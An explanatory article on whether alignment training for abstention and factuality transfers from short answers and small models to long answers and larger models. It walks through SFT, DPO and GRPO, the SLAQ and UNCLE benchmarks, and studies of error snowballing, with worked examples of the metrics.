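# Do alignment training methods developed on short answers and small models carry over to long answers and larger models?

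## What does it mean for an alignment method to transfer?

After a language model learns to predict the next word across a huge collection of text, a stage called pretraining, its developers use alignment training to change how it behaves. For example, they may train it to admit when it doesn't know something, refuse harmful requests, or stop telling users what they want to hear. Researchers develop many of these methods on questions with answers of a few words, and on small models with 1 to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). The models most people use are far larger, often reason at length before they answer, and write long texts. In the loosest sense, transfer means that a method or its effects carry over to these larger models and longer answers.

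Suppose a small model guesses "1951" when asked for Yo-Yo Ma's year of birth, which is 1955. Researchers train it on thousands of short questions until it replies "I don't know" to those it cannot answer, including this one. When a user then asks for a biography of Yo-Yo Ma, the model may say it is unsure of the year, leave the year out, or state 1951 as fact. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) illustrates fact-checking with a sample biography that contains this last error. The training on short questions included no biographies, so it doesn't guarantee any of these outcomes.

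The reply to the question is a short-form answer, a few words or one sentence that a grader can check against a single reference answer. The biography is a long-form answer, a paragraph or more with many separate claims, some of which may be right and others wrong. Abstention means saying "I don't know" for lack of knowledge. It differs from refusal, which means declining a request because fulfilling it would do harm.

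### Why research starts with short answers and small models

A program can compare a short answer such as "1955" with a reference answer at almost no cost. Checking a biography takes far more work. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, paid freelancers about $4 to check each one against Wikipedia, and Tian and colleagues reported a time of roughly nine minutes per text. Automatic checkers have cut that cost, but they still have to split the text into claims and look up each one. Training requires even more checking, because most methods need several sampled answers to each prompt. One technique that Tian and colleagues tested turns each claim into a question and samples 20 answers to measure the model's consistency. ChatGPT's biographies in the FActScore study held about 35 claims each, so scoring one this way would take about 700 samples.

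Developing a training method also takes more computation on larger models. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, estimates that developing a training recipe can easily take 10 to 100 times the computation of the final runs. Developing Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe, took on the order of thousands of experiments and evaluations with 7-billion-parameter models. For Olmo 3, an open model with 32 billion parameters, testing four learning rates in one stage of training used 256 processors for 36 hours per setting, or about 1,500 processor-days in all. Few university groups can pay for that once, let alone repeat it with different random seeds.

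Researchers outside the large companies also need open-weight models, whose parameters they can download and change. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (Sinha, Garg and colleagues, 2026) applied six training methods to three open models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, producing 18 trained models to compare. Repeating this with models 30 times larger would be a major industrial project.

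### Three changes of setting

Between the laboratory test and the finished product, developers usually change three things together.

Longer answers contain more claims, including claims that depend on one another. Min and colleagues found that claims late in a biography were wrong more often than early ones. They suggest this is because later details are rarer in the training text and early errors lead to more errors.

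Longer reasoning means that the model works through the problem in a written reasoning trace before it gives the final answer, which may still be a single word. Training that scores only the final answer does not check the trace, and training on direct answers includes no trace.

Larger models store more facts and behave differently before alignment training begins. A method that teaches a model to abstain when it doesn't know the answer has many such questions to work with in a small model, but fewer in a larger one. Researchers who move to a larger model often switch model families too, which can change the results even at a fixed size. In the comparison by Sinha and colleagues, a method called ORPO cut the average score of Llama-3.2-3B on a conversation test from 6.33 to 2.12, but lowered that of SmolLM3-3B only from 4.84 to 4.70. Llama's large drop may be due to poorly chosen training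 settings as much as to the method, but a developer who copied both would still have seen it.

If a method worked on trivia questions with an 8-billion-parameter model but failed in a large reasoning model that writes reports, any of these changes could be the cause. Only experiments that vary one change at a time can separate their effects.

### Method transfer and behaviour transfer

Researchers use "transfer" for two different results. Method transfer means that the same training procedure also works when it is run again in a new setting. Behaviour transfer means that a model trained in only one setting also behaves as trained in another. Suppose a procedure has trained a model to admit gaps in its knowledge when it answers short questions. The method has transferred if training the model with the same procedure on biographies that admit their gaps produces a model that admits gaps in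 new biographies. The behaviour has transferred if a model trained only on short questions begins to admit gaps in biographies.

Behaviour transfer takes developers less work than the other kind because it needs no new data, scoring or training. It is also the one safety depends on when users bring situations the model wasn't trained for.

Researchers can test both behaviour transfer and method transfer across answer lengths. In *UNCLE*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained copies of the same models on only short or only long answers, using a similar two-stage procedure, and tested every copy on paired short and long questions. On the long questions, the results of the copies trained on short answers measure behaviour transfer, and those of the copies trained on long answers measure method transfer.

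Across model sizes, only method transfer can be tested directly. The weight changes from training an 8-billion-parameter model can't be applied to a 70-billion-parameter model, because its weight matrices have different shapes. A developer has to train the larger model anew, and having it imitate text that the small model wrote would also be new training. Reasoning is more like answer length, because the same trained model can be tested under both conditions, at least if it can answer both with and without a reasoning trace.

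### Three training methods

Most of the experiments on transfer use one of three procedures, or two in sequence.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes SFT as the first of three steps behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, using demonstrations of the desired replies written by people. The model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) in the example answer, and training raises that probability. Pretraining has the same objective, but Lambert explains that in SFT developers leave the prompt's tokens out of the calculation, so the model learns to write responses rather than predict users' questions. To teach abstention, a researcher collects questions that the model gets wrong and writes "I don't know" as the example answer. In a short-form answer, those few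 tokens are the only ones the model is trained on. In a 150-word biography, the admission of doubt is a small part of the text, and its tokens count no more than the others in training.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of answers so that the better one becomes more likely than the worse one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced it and tested it on models of up to 6 billion parameters. The quantity that training minimises is

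$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\big)\big], \qquad \rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the better answer and $y_l$ the worse one. $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference copy, usually the model after SFT. The fraction $\rho(y)$, computed for each answer, is the answer's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the reference. The function $\sigma$ turns the difference between the two terms into a number between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how tightly training holds the model to the reference. At the start, both fractions equal 1, the difference is 0 and the loss is about 0.69. The loss falls as the better answer becomes more likely relative to the worse one. The update is strongest for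 pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order.

Before direct preference optimization (DPO), developers usually trained a separate reward model on people's choices between answers, then ran reinforcement learning against it. Rafailov and colleagues showed that $\beta$ times the log of a fraction can replace that reward. The fraction is the answer's probability under the model being trained, divided by its probability under the reference model. The exact reward has one more term, which is hard to compute, but it depends only on the prompt and so cancels when DPO compares two answers to the same prompt. Tian and colleagues built their pairs by preferring whichever biography scored higher for truthfulness, and the preferred biography may well contain errors. Because DPO compares whole answers, it makes those errors more likely along with the rest of the text.

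Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning: the model writes several answers to one prompt, a scoring rule gives each a reward, and training compares each reward with the group's average. For answer $i$ out of $G$ answers, the group advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G) + \delta}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward, std is the standard deviation and $\delta$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

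Suppose a correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. A model responds to a birth-year question four times, with one correct answer, one abstention and two wrong answers. The mean reward is −0.25 and the advantages are about 1.5, 0.3, −0.9 and −0.9, so training encourages the abstention. On an easier question, with three correct answers and one abstention, the abstention has an advantage of about −1.7, so training discourages it. GRPO therefore adapts to what each model can answer, which is a reason to expect the method to carry over to other sizes. When all four responses earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

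GRPO needs no critic, the second network that older reinforcement learning methods train to predict rewards. *OR Else* (2026) describes GRPO's later use at larger scale in DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. It also describes a known bias in GRPO's optimisation that can favour longer responses. This bias complicates research on answer length, because the training itself may change the length.

### Scoring short and long answers

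Every short-form answer is correct, wrong or an abstention, and accuracy, the hallucination rate and the abstention rate are the shares of answers in each group. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, gets 40 wrong and abstains on 10, and after training the counts are 45, 15 and 40. Accuracy has dropped from 50% to 45%, while the hallucination rate has fallen from 40% to 15%. Some researchers count only the questions the model tried to answer, in which case the share of correct answers rises from 56% to 75%, so a reader has to know which denominator a paper uses.

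The FActScore study set the pattern for measuring the accuracy of long-form answers. Min and colleagues asked models for biographies of 183 people, split each text into atomic claims (statements carrying one piece of information) and checked every claim against Wikipedia. Claim precision is the share of an answer's atomic claims that are correct, which here means supported by Wikipedia. Whole sentences would have been too coarse a unit, since 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. The 2023 version of ChatGPT reached a claim precision of 58%, excluding the 14% of prompts on which it abstained.

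*OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the measure, lists the assumptions behind it: there is no debate about whether the source supports a claim, all claims matter equally, and the source does not contradict itself. Biographies checked against Wikipedia fit these assumptions fairly well, but answers about contested history or medical advice would fit them less well.

Suppose an answer reads, "Yo-Yo Ma was born in Paris in 1951. He took up the cello at ten and later graduated from Harvard." It contains five atomic claims. Three are correct: he was born in Paris, he plays the cello and he graduated from Harvard. The other two, that he was born in 1951 and that he took up the cello at ten, are wrong (he was four when he started). Claim precision is therefore 3 out of 5, or 60%. Other versions of the text would score as follows, if the checker counts only claims stated as fact.

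| Version of the biography | Correct | Wrong | Marked as unsure | Claim precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 3 | 2 | 0 | 60% |
| Both wrong claims left out | 3 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Both wrong claims replaced by an admission of doubt | 3 | 0 | 2 | 100% |
| Only "Yo-Yo Ma plays the cello" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| As written, plus five more correct claims | 8 | 2 | 0 | 80% |

A model can raise its precision by writing almost nothing, or by adding facts it is unlikely to get wrong alongside its errors. Researchers guard against this by also reporting the number of claims, preferably counting correct and wrong ones separately.

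LongFact, a later test of long answers, includes the number of claims in the score. According to *HalluLens* (2025), an automatic checker looks up the claims with Google Search, and the final score, F1@K, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Recall compares the number of correct claims in the answer with K, the number of facts that readers would want. With K set at 5, the one-claim biography in the table has a precision of 100%, a recall of 20% and an F1 of 33%. Real models show the same effect. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision in the LongFact results, 92.8%, but its F1@64 was 73.5, compared with 95.0 for GPT-4 Turbo.

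### The transfer ratio

A simple measure of transfer is the gain in the new setting divided by the gain in the training setting. A ratio of 1 means the whole gain carried over, 0 means none did, and a negative ratio means the training did harm in the new setting. This ratio is a rough aid to reading results, not an established metric.

Yang and colleagues, for example, measured how often a model marks a fact as uncertain when it does not know it. They counted a fact as unknown if the model failed the short question five times out of five. Training Llama 3 8B on short answers raised this rate from 2.4% to 38.6% on short questions, a gain of 36.2 points, and from 1.1% to 13.4% on long ones, a gain of 12.3 points. Dividing the second gain by the first gives a ratio of 0.34 for behaviour transfer. Training a separate copy on long answers instead raised the rate on long questions to 40.7%, a gain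 of 39.6 points. Dividing that by the same 36.2 points gives a ratio of 1.09 for method transfer.

Such ratios can mislead when the two settings start from different baselines. If training cuts a small model's hallucination rate from 60% to 30% and a larger model's from 10% to 4%, the ratio is 0.2, which suggests poor transfer even though the larger model lost a greater share of its errors. The ratio can also mislead when a model has little room to improve. When Yang and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, short questions, it correctly stated 97.4% of the facts it knew, so no method could have added more than 2.6 points. When the gain in the training setting is close to zero, the ratio can take almost any value.

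Losses are harder to notice when they appear in another metric. The long-trained copy of Llama 3 8B had a ratio of 1.09, but the share of its known facts that it stated correctly in long answers fell from 81.6% to 57.6%. Yang and colleagues also report the share of all facts that a model handles properly, either by stating a known fact correctly or by marking an unknown one as uncertain. Short training raised this share by 7.9 points on short questions. On long questions, it fell by 0.2 points after short training and rose by 0.4 points after long training, so both ratios are close to zero by this measure.

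## Do models state the same facts correctly in short and long answers?

A model that gives Yo-Yo Ma's year of birth correctly when asked only for that may still get it wrong in a biography. This can happen before anyone has trained the model to be more careful, which complicates every test of whether such training carries over to long answers. Yang and colleagues, for example, used short questions to decide which facts a model knows. If the model gets some of those facts wrong in long answers anyway, not every error there means that the training failed to carry over.

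### The SLAQ benchmark

Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, measured this gap with a benchmark called SLAQ (Short-Long Form Alignment for Factual Question Answering). They took 600 topics from 15 categories of English Wikipedia, half from the most viewed pages and half from the least viewed. For each topic, OpenAI's o3-mini-high wrote five short questions with one correct answer each, and one long query asking for the same five facts. For example, the short questions on the Punic Wars ask when the First Punic War took place, how long the wars lasted, which two powers fought, who the famous Carthaginian general was and what he brought into Italy. The long query asks for a discussion of the wars that covers these points in the same order. The researchers checked all 3,000 short questions and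 600 long queries by hand and found problems in 77.

They then tested 16 open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Each model answered each short question separately in one sentence, and the long query in a single text. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded every answer against the reference. A paragraph with five requested facts is near the short end of long-form writing, so SLAQ tests a much smaller change than going from a trivia question to a report.

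### How often the two answers agree

For question $k$, let $S_k$ be 1 if the short answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let $L_k$ be the same for that fact in the long answer. Each topic has five questions, so its short-form accuracy, long-form accuracy and alignment are

$$F_S = \frac{S_1 + \dots + S_5}{5}, \qquad F_L = \frac{L_1 + \dots + L_5}{5}, \qquad \text{Align} = 1 - \frac{|S_1 - L_1| + \dots + |S_5 - L_5|}{5}$$

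where $|S_k - L_k|$ is 0 if the two results for question $k$ match and 1 if they don't. "Alignment" here means agreement in correctness and has nothing to do with alignment training. The two answers need not match. If a model dates the First Punic War to 264–243 BCE in one answer and to 264–241 AD in the other, both are wrong (the war lasted from 264 to 241 BCE), so they count as aligned.

A further score, signed alignment, separates agreement on right answers from agreement on wrong ones:

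$$\text{Align}_{\pm} = \frac{A_1 + \dots + A_5}{5}, \qquad A_k = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } S_k = L_k = 1 \\ -1 & \text{if } S_k = L_k = 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } S_k \neq L_k \end{cases}$$

Suppose a model is asked five questions and answers 1, 2 and 4 correctly in short form, but only 1 and 4 in the long answer. Its accuracy is 60% in short form and 40% in long form. Alignment is 80%, because four of the five results match. Signed alignment is 0, because the model gets two questions right both times and two wrong both times.

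Nearly all the models had an alignment of 73–78% between their short and long answers. Most answered 30–50% of the questions correctly in either format, and all but the two smallest, Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3 1B, did better on short questions. When the two answers disagreed, the short one was usually correct and the long one wrong.

Signed alignment ranged from −0.01 to −0.51, which Obaid ul Islam and colleagues call their most critical finding. But this score adds no information about consistency, because it always equals $F_S + F_L - 1$. (Each fact adds 2 to the count of correct answers if the model gets it right both times, 1 if it gets it right once, and 0 if it gets it wrong both times.) A negative value therefore means only that the model's average accuracy across the two formats is below 50%.

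Together, though, the two scores show how much of the agreement comes from errors. At 75% alignment, the model with the best signed score got about 37% of the facts right in both short and long answers, and 38% wrong in both. The model with the worst signed score got about 12% right in both and 63% wrong in both.

Some of the disagreement comes from grading errors. Gemini matched a human annotator on 92.0% of the short answers and 94.8% of the facts in long ones. If its errors in the two formats are independent, a perfectly consistent model would be graded as consistent about 88% of the time. That would account for roughly 12 of the 22–27 points of disagreement, or fewer if Gemini makes errors on the same facts in both formats.

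The grading rules were also harder on long answers. Gemini had to mark a fact wrong if the long answer left it out, and lean towards "wrong" if the answer only implied it, even though the model had been told to be concise. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from facts the model omitted rather than facts it stated wrongly. A user who wanted all five facts would be missing some either way, but an omission would not mislead them.

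### Later facts and runs of errors

In the long answers, accuracy fell steadily from 51.3% for the first requested fact to 30.1% for the fifth, about 5 points per position. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues suggest that handling several requests at once puts a growing load on the model. But o3-mini-high may also have written its questions about the best-known facts first. The long query kept the same order, so the fifth fact may have been harder in any format. Short-form accuracy at each position would help settle this, but the study reports it only for all five questions together. Shuffling the points in the long query would be a better test.

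Accuracy also varied with whether the preceding answers were correct. It rose from a baseline of 30% to 57% after four correct answers in a row, and fell from 45% to 24% after three errors in a row. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues describe this as momentum, in which a correct or incorrect answer makes another of the same kind more likely.

The same pattern can appear without any influence between answers, simply because some topics are easier than others. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly on the easy half of the topics and 20% on the hard half, whatever it wrote before. Its overall accuracy is 40%. Four correct answers in a row have a probability of $0.6^4 = 0.1296$ on an easy topic and $0.2^4 = 0.0016$ on a hard one. After such a run, the topic is therefore easy with a probability of 98.8%, and the chance that the fifth answer is correct is

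$$0.988 \times 0.6 + 0.012 \times 0.2 \approx 0.60$$

Three errors in a row have a probability of $0.4^3 = 0.064$ on an easy topic and $0.8^3 = 0.512$ on a hard one, so the chance that the next answer is correct is

$$0.111 \times 0.6 + 0.889 \times 0.2 \approx 0.24$$

The baselines are also consistent with this. A run of zero correct answers means that the previous answer was wrong, and a run of zero errors means that it was correct.

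| Preceding answers | Accuracy in SLAQ | Accuracy in the example |
|---|---|---|
| One wrong answer | 30% | 33% |
| Four correct answers in a row | 57% | 60% |
| One correct answer | 45% | 50% |
| Three wrong answers in a row | 24% | 24% |

The 60% and 20% are invented, so this match doesn't show that difficulty explains the whole effect. But SLAQ deliberately mixes popular and obscure topics, and the study doesn't control for the difference. If the published figures pool all 16 models, as they appear to, runs of correct answers will also come more often from stronger models. Position matters too, because three errors in a row can only come before the fourth or fifth fact, where accuracy is already about 35% and 30%.

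The short answers could serve as a control. A model writes each of them without seeing the other four, so an error in one can't cause an error in another. If runs of correct and wrong answers are as common among the short answers as in the long ones, difficulty is enough to explain the runs.

### Do early errors cause later ones?

The idea that one false statement leads a model to make more predates SLAQ. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023) reported this for ChatGPT and GPT-4 on simple multi-step problems. It proposed that this happens because language models learn to write text consistent with the preceding text, including their own mistakes. It only hypothesized that the same happens in open-ended writing.

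Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, tested it on biographies, mainly with GPT-4o. Longer biographies did contain a larger share of errors. Claim precision fell from 94.5% when they asked for about 100 words to 90.5% for about 500. To see whether errors spread within a text, they marked each atomic claim $x_t$ as 0 if supported and 1 if not, then correlated this series with itself, shifted by $k$ claims:

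$$r_k = \frac{d_1 d_{1+k} + d_2 d_{2+k} + \dots + d_{N-k}\, d_N}{d_1^2 + d_2^2 + \dots + d_N^2}$$

Here $N$ is the number of claims in the biography, and $d_t = x_t - \bar{x}$ is the value for claim $t$ minus the biography's own error rate $\bar{x}$. Subtracting that rate prevents a biography of an obscure person from creating a correlation merely by having many errors. SLAQ's analysis of runs lacks this control. The correlation between neighbouring claims was about 0.1 for GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 and 0.18 for Llama 3.1 8B, and it was close to zero for claims further apart. Even the correlation between neighbours may not mean that one error caused the other, since a checker often splits a single mistaken sentence into several claims.

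Zhao and colleagues also deliberately put errors in the first sentence of each biography and had GPT-4o continue from there. For example, they changed Harrison Ford's date of birth from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943. If errors snowball, the rest of the text should be less accurate.

| Part of the biography | Precision with the original opening | Precision with the altered opening |
|---|---|---|
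| First sentence | 97.1% | 83.0% |
| Second sentence | 92.0% | 91.5% |
| Everything after the first sentence | 90.8% | 91.2% |

The altered opening made almost no difference to what followed. This is good evidence that such small errors don't snowball, but little else in a biography depends on an exact date of birth. A mistake about the person's profession, or confusion with someone of the same name, could cause more errors later on.

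Zhao and colleagues found that the decline in long texts is better explained by the model running out of facts it knows well. When they asked GPT-4o for 400 words on a person's early life and, separately, 400 words on the person's career, precision across the two texts was 86.0%. When each 400-word text instead covered both subjects, with 200 words on each, precision was 88.3%. The length of the preceding text made no clear difference by itself. A 200-word section on someone's career was about 92.5% correct whether 100 or 400 words on their early life came before it.

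In SLAQ, the model doesn't choose which facts to state, so it can't run out of them in quite this way. But if o3-mini-high used up the prominent facts in its first questions, the effect on accuracy would look the same.

The evidence that errors cause further errors is stronger for tasks in which a model repeats the same kind of step many times. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each, then gave them a word each turn and asked them to add its number to a running total. They then replaced the model's earlier replies with a history containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors they inserted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, even though they scored only whether the latest addition was right. Larger models were no more resistant to this effect, but models that reasoned before answering were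 more resistant.

Two later studies examine how wrong answers in the context affect a model that is still trying to solve the problem. *Contextual Drag* (2026) reports that reasoning models did worse on a problem after seeing failed attempts at it, even when an attempt was labeled as wrong. The effect was strongest in small open models and weaker in frontier ones. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that models repeated wrong multiple-choice answers from their context and became more confident, even though the experimenters had picked those answers at random.

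In all three studies, the model could copy the earlier error, such as a wrong answer or a flawed line of reasoning. In a biography, the next claim usually concerns a different fact, which may be why Zhao and colleagues found that errors spread so little. This suggests that snowballing is a greater danger in long arguments than in lists of facts.

### Comparing the model's internals

Obaid ul Islam and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the models. They chose 60 facts for each of four Qwen models with about 1 to 4 billion parameters, which gave 240 pairs of short and long answers. In half of the pairs both answers were correct, and in the other half only one was.

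They measured which components helped to produce each token of an answer by switching off one component at a time. The components were attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and MLP layers, which process it at each position. Setting a component's output to zero changes the token's logit, the raw score from which the model computes the token's probability. The importance of component $c$ for token $t$ is the share of the score that disappears:

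$$\text{importance}(c,t) = \frac{\text{logit}_t^{\text{base}} - \text{logit}_t^{\text{ablated}}}{\text{logit}_t^{\text{base}}}$$

The researchers started with the most important component and added others until the set recovered at least 90% of the original score. They then compared the sets for the short and long answers, matching up tokens where the wording differed. The number of shared components divided by the number in either set averaged 0.316 when both answers were correct and 0.272 when only one was. Five other measures of similarity were also higher when both answers were correct.

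A simple classifier used the six measures to predict which group a pair belonged to. Its accuracy was 78% according to the abstract and 76% according to the detailed results, compared with 50% for guessing. The best single measure was how similar the two answers were in which attention heads mattered most.

These results show that the internal similarity of two answers is related to whether both are correct, but not that the model retrieves facts by separate processes in short and long answers. When only one answer is correct, the two contain different words, such as "1955" and "1951", which may depend on different components in any format. A fair comparison would include pairs of short answers to reworded versions of the same question, where one answer is right and the other is wrong. If the components differ just as much in these pairs, the difference has little to do with answer length.

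The choice of pairs also makes the prediction less impressive. The sample leaves out facts that the model got wrong both times, so whenever the two answers state different things, exactly one of them is correct. A reader could therefore sort the pairs almost perfectly by comparing the two answers, without looking inside the model.

Even for facts that were correct both times, the short and long answers shared less than a third of the components. This suggests that the format changes the model's internal activity a great deal even when the fact stays correct, so a hallucination probe trained only on short answers would have to work on different activity in long ones. An experiment could test whether those changes cause the errors by making the long answer use the components from the short one and checking whether the fact is then correct.

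### Does the gap shrink in larger models?

Obaid ul Islam and colleagues conclude from the steady alignment scores of 73–78% that this level of consistency is an intrinsic property of modern language models and does not improve with scale. Their largest model had 12 billion parameters, so they did not directly test the far larger models most people use. The alignment score is also a poor way to detect improvement, because a weak model can reach 75% by getting the same facts wrong in both short and long answers.

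A more useful measure is the share of facts a model gets right in one format that it also gets right in the other. Assuming an alignment of 75% at both ends of the signed-alignment range, this share was about 49% for the least accurate model and 75% for the most accurate. By this measure, the more accurate models were clearly more consistent, even within SLAQ's narrow range of sizes.

Alignment also cannot stay near 75% as accuracy rises, because it can never be lower than $F_S + F_L - 1$. A model that gets 95% of the facts right in each format must therefore have an alignment of at least 90%. Harder questions could lower alignment again, but the drop would reflect the choice of questions as well as the model.

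Hagström, Saynova and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency*, found that larger LLaMA and Atlas models answered reworded questions more consistently than smaller ones. They varied the wording of the question rather than the length of the answer, so their result makes a similar improvement with size plausible in SLAQ but doesn't establish it.

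*On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models become less accurate when asked for several things at once. Seven open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters did the same tasks alone and in groups. One set of tasks contained 1,548 easy factual questions on topics such as capitals and chemical symbols. Qwen3 8B scored 91.7% when asked one question at a time and 92.0% when asked six in one prompt. Qwen3.8 27B scored 93.3% and 93.4%. Only one model did worse with six questions, falling from 81.5% to 28.6%, largely because it often broke the required answer format.

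Putting several requests in one prompt is therefore not enough to cause SLAQ's gap, at least for well-known facts. But these models reasoned before answering, and their replies were numbered lists of single words or numbers, which are effectively several short answers. SLAQ's gap might still come from writing connected prose, from obscure facts or from answering without a reasoning trace.

On harder tasks, however, accuracy fell. Li and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 5, a frontier model released in July 2026, on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. They selected questions that it had answered correctly in all three attempts when asked alone. When they put ten of these in one prompt, its accuracy fell by about 7 points. On maths problems in groups of 20, most of the open models lost more accuracy on problems towards the end of the prompt, and also reasoned less about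 them. Qwen3.8 27B, the largest open model tested, lost no more accuracy at the end than at the beginning. Li and colleagues attribute this to its training rather than its size, because two versions of the same 8-billion-parameter model with different training also differed in how much they reduced their reasoning on later problems.

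## Does training on short questions teach a model to admit ignorance in long answers?

A model writing a biography usually knows some of the facts but not others, so to be honest it has to state the ones it knows and admit doubt about the rest. Researchers can train models fairly well to say "I don't know" when they can't answer a short question. If this behaviour carried over to long answers, the same models would also admit which facts in a biography they were unsure of.

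### Training abstention on short answers

Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, first tested what Llama 2 7B knew by asking it each question in TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, ten times. If all ten answers were correct, they treated the question as known and used one of those answers as the training answer. Otherwise, they treated it as unknown and used a fixed sentence saying that the question was beyond the model's knowledge.

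They ran SFT on these examples. For DPO, they used half the questions for SFT and sampled new answers to the other half to build preference pairs. They ranked a correct answer above an abstention on known questions, and ranked an abstention above a wrong answer on unknown questions.

By this strict standard, 45% of the test questions counted as known to Llama 2. After SFT, the model abstained on 84% of the unknown questions, but also on 43% of the known ones. DPO made it less cautious, lowering abstention on the unknown questions to 70% but raising the share of all questions it answered correctly from 28.6% to 39.3%.

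The behaviour carried over to other short questions. On a set of real Google queries, the model answered correctly or rightly abstained 69.9% of the time after SFT and 66.5% after DPO, compared with 61.5% when Cheng and colleagues only prompted it to admit what it didn't know.

The examples have to reflect the model's own knowledge. When Cheng and colleagues trained Llama 2 on labels made from the answers of another model, Baichuan2 7B, Llama 2 answered only 8.9% of the test questions correctly. Those labels marked more questions as unknown, and Llama 2 learned to abstain on many that it could have answered.

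### Labelling a paragraph claim by claim

This procedure doesn't work well for a biography, because a single label has to cover many claims. Suppose a biography has 35 claims, each with an independent 99% chance of being correct. The model would write one biography without errors 70% of the time, but ten in a row only about 3% of the time. Under Cheng and colleagues' rule, nearly every biography would count as unknown, and the model would learn not to write them. A looser rule would count the biography as known and train the model to repeat any errors in it.

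Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *LoGU*, labelled individual claims instead. GPT-4o split a model's long answer into atomic claims and checked each one against Wikipedia or search results. It then rewrote the wrong claims as specific admissions of uncertainty, such as not being sure when someone was born, and combined them with the correct claims into a new answer for SFT. For DPO, GPT-4o also wrote a bad answer that expressed doubt about the correct claims and kept the wrong ones. The training pairs ranked the SFT answer above the original, and the original above the bad answer.

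To keep the text readable, the researchers limited the share of statements that admit doubt. With a limit of 20%, a text with 12 correct claims could contain three such statements, and the researchers dropped any wrong claims beyond those three. LoGU therefore trains a model to leave out some claims as well as to admit doubt about others.

On biographies, LoGU raised precision, the share of claims that are correct, from 51.9% to 71.4% for Llama 3 8B and from 38.8% to 65.4% for Mistral 7B. Mistral's wrong claims per biography fell from 27.9 to 6.5 on average, and its correct claims fell from 17.7 to 12.3. The tradeoff was worse on LongFact, where Mistral made few errors to begin with and lost 6.6 correct claims per answer while removing 2.5 wrong ones. Llama's precision also rose from 77.9% to 87.3% on a set of ambiguous questions that were not part of the training.

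Abstention training can therefore transfer as a method to long answers when the labels fit them. LoGU doesn't test whether abstention learned from short answers carries over to long ones, because it has no model trained only on short answers.

### Testing the same facts in both formats

Yang and colleagues built UNCLE for that comparison. They took facts on 1,066 people, companies, films, astronomical objects and diseases from Wikidata, a public database, and wrote 3,932 long questions and more than 20,000 short ones. One long question asks for a paragraph on the film *V for Vendetta* that covers its length, original language, production designer, producer, distribution format and awards. Six short questions ask for the same facts one at a time. Both versions tell the model to say when it is unsure of something.

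A fact counts as known if the model gets the short question right at least once in five attempts. GPT-4o then sorts the facts in the model's answers into correct, wrong and uncertain, which gives five measures:

- factual accuracy: the share of facts stated with certainty that are correct
- uncertain accuracy: the share of expressed doubts that concern unknown facts
- unknown-to-uncertain rate (UUR): the share of unknown facts that the model marks as uncertain
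- known-to-correct rate (KCR): the share of known facts that it states correctly
- expression accuracy (EA): the share of all facts that it handles properly, by stating a known fact correctly or marking an unknown one as uncertain

Before any training, ten models, including GPT-4, marked at most 6% of unknown facts as uncertain in either format, even though they were prompted to do so.

Yang and colleagues then trained three copies each of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Short-DPO followed Cheng and colleagues' procedure on TriviaQA, Long-DPO followed LoGU, and Mix-DPO used 30% short and 70% long examples. Each copy received 40,000 examples for SFT and 20,000 for DPO. The results, in percent, were:

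| Model and training | Short UUR | Short KCR | Short EA | Long UUR | Long KCR | Long EA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, untrained | 2.4 | 89.2 | 55.8 | 1.1 | 81.6 | 50.7 |
| Llama, Short-DPO | 38.6 | 79.5 | 63.7 | 13.4 | 73.7 | 50.5 |
| Llama, Mix-DPO | 38.1 | 79.4 | 63.5 | 34.2 | 65.7 | 53.6 |
| Llama, Long-DPO | 71.3 | 61.0 | 65.0 | 40.7 | 57.6 | 51.1 |
| Mistral, untrained | 3.5 | 89.7 | 53.8 | 2.2 | 78.9 | 46.9 |
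| Mistral, Short-DPO | 45.8 | 77.0 | 64.1 | 10.8 | 79.5 | 47.0 |
| Mistral, Mix-DPO | 28.1 | 81.9 | 59.5 | 43.1 | 61.2 | 53.7 |
| Mistral, Long-DPO | 58.1 | 62.7 | 60.8 | 37.8 | 62.2 | 52.0 |

"Untrained" here means without the extra training in uncertainty, since both models had already been through ordinary alignment training.

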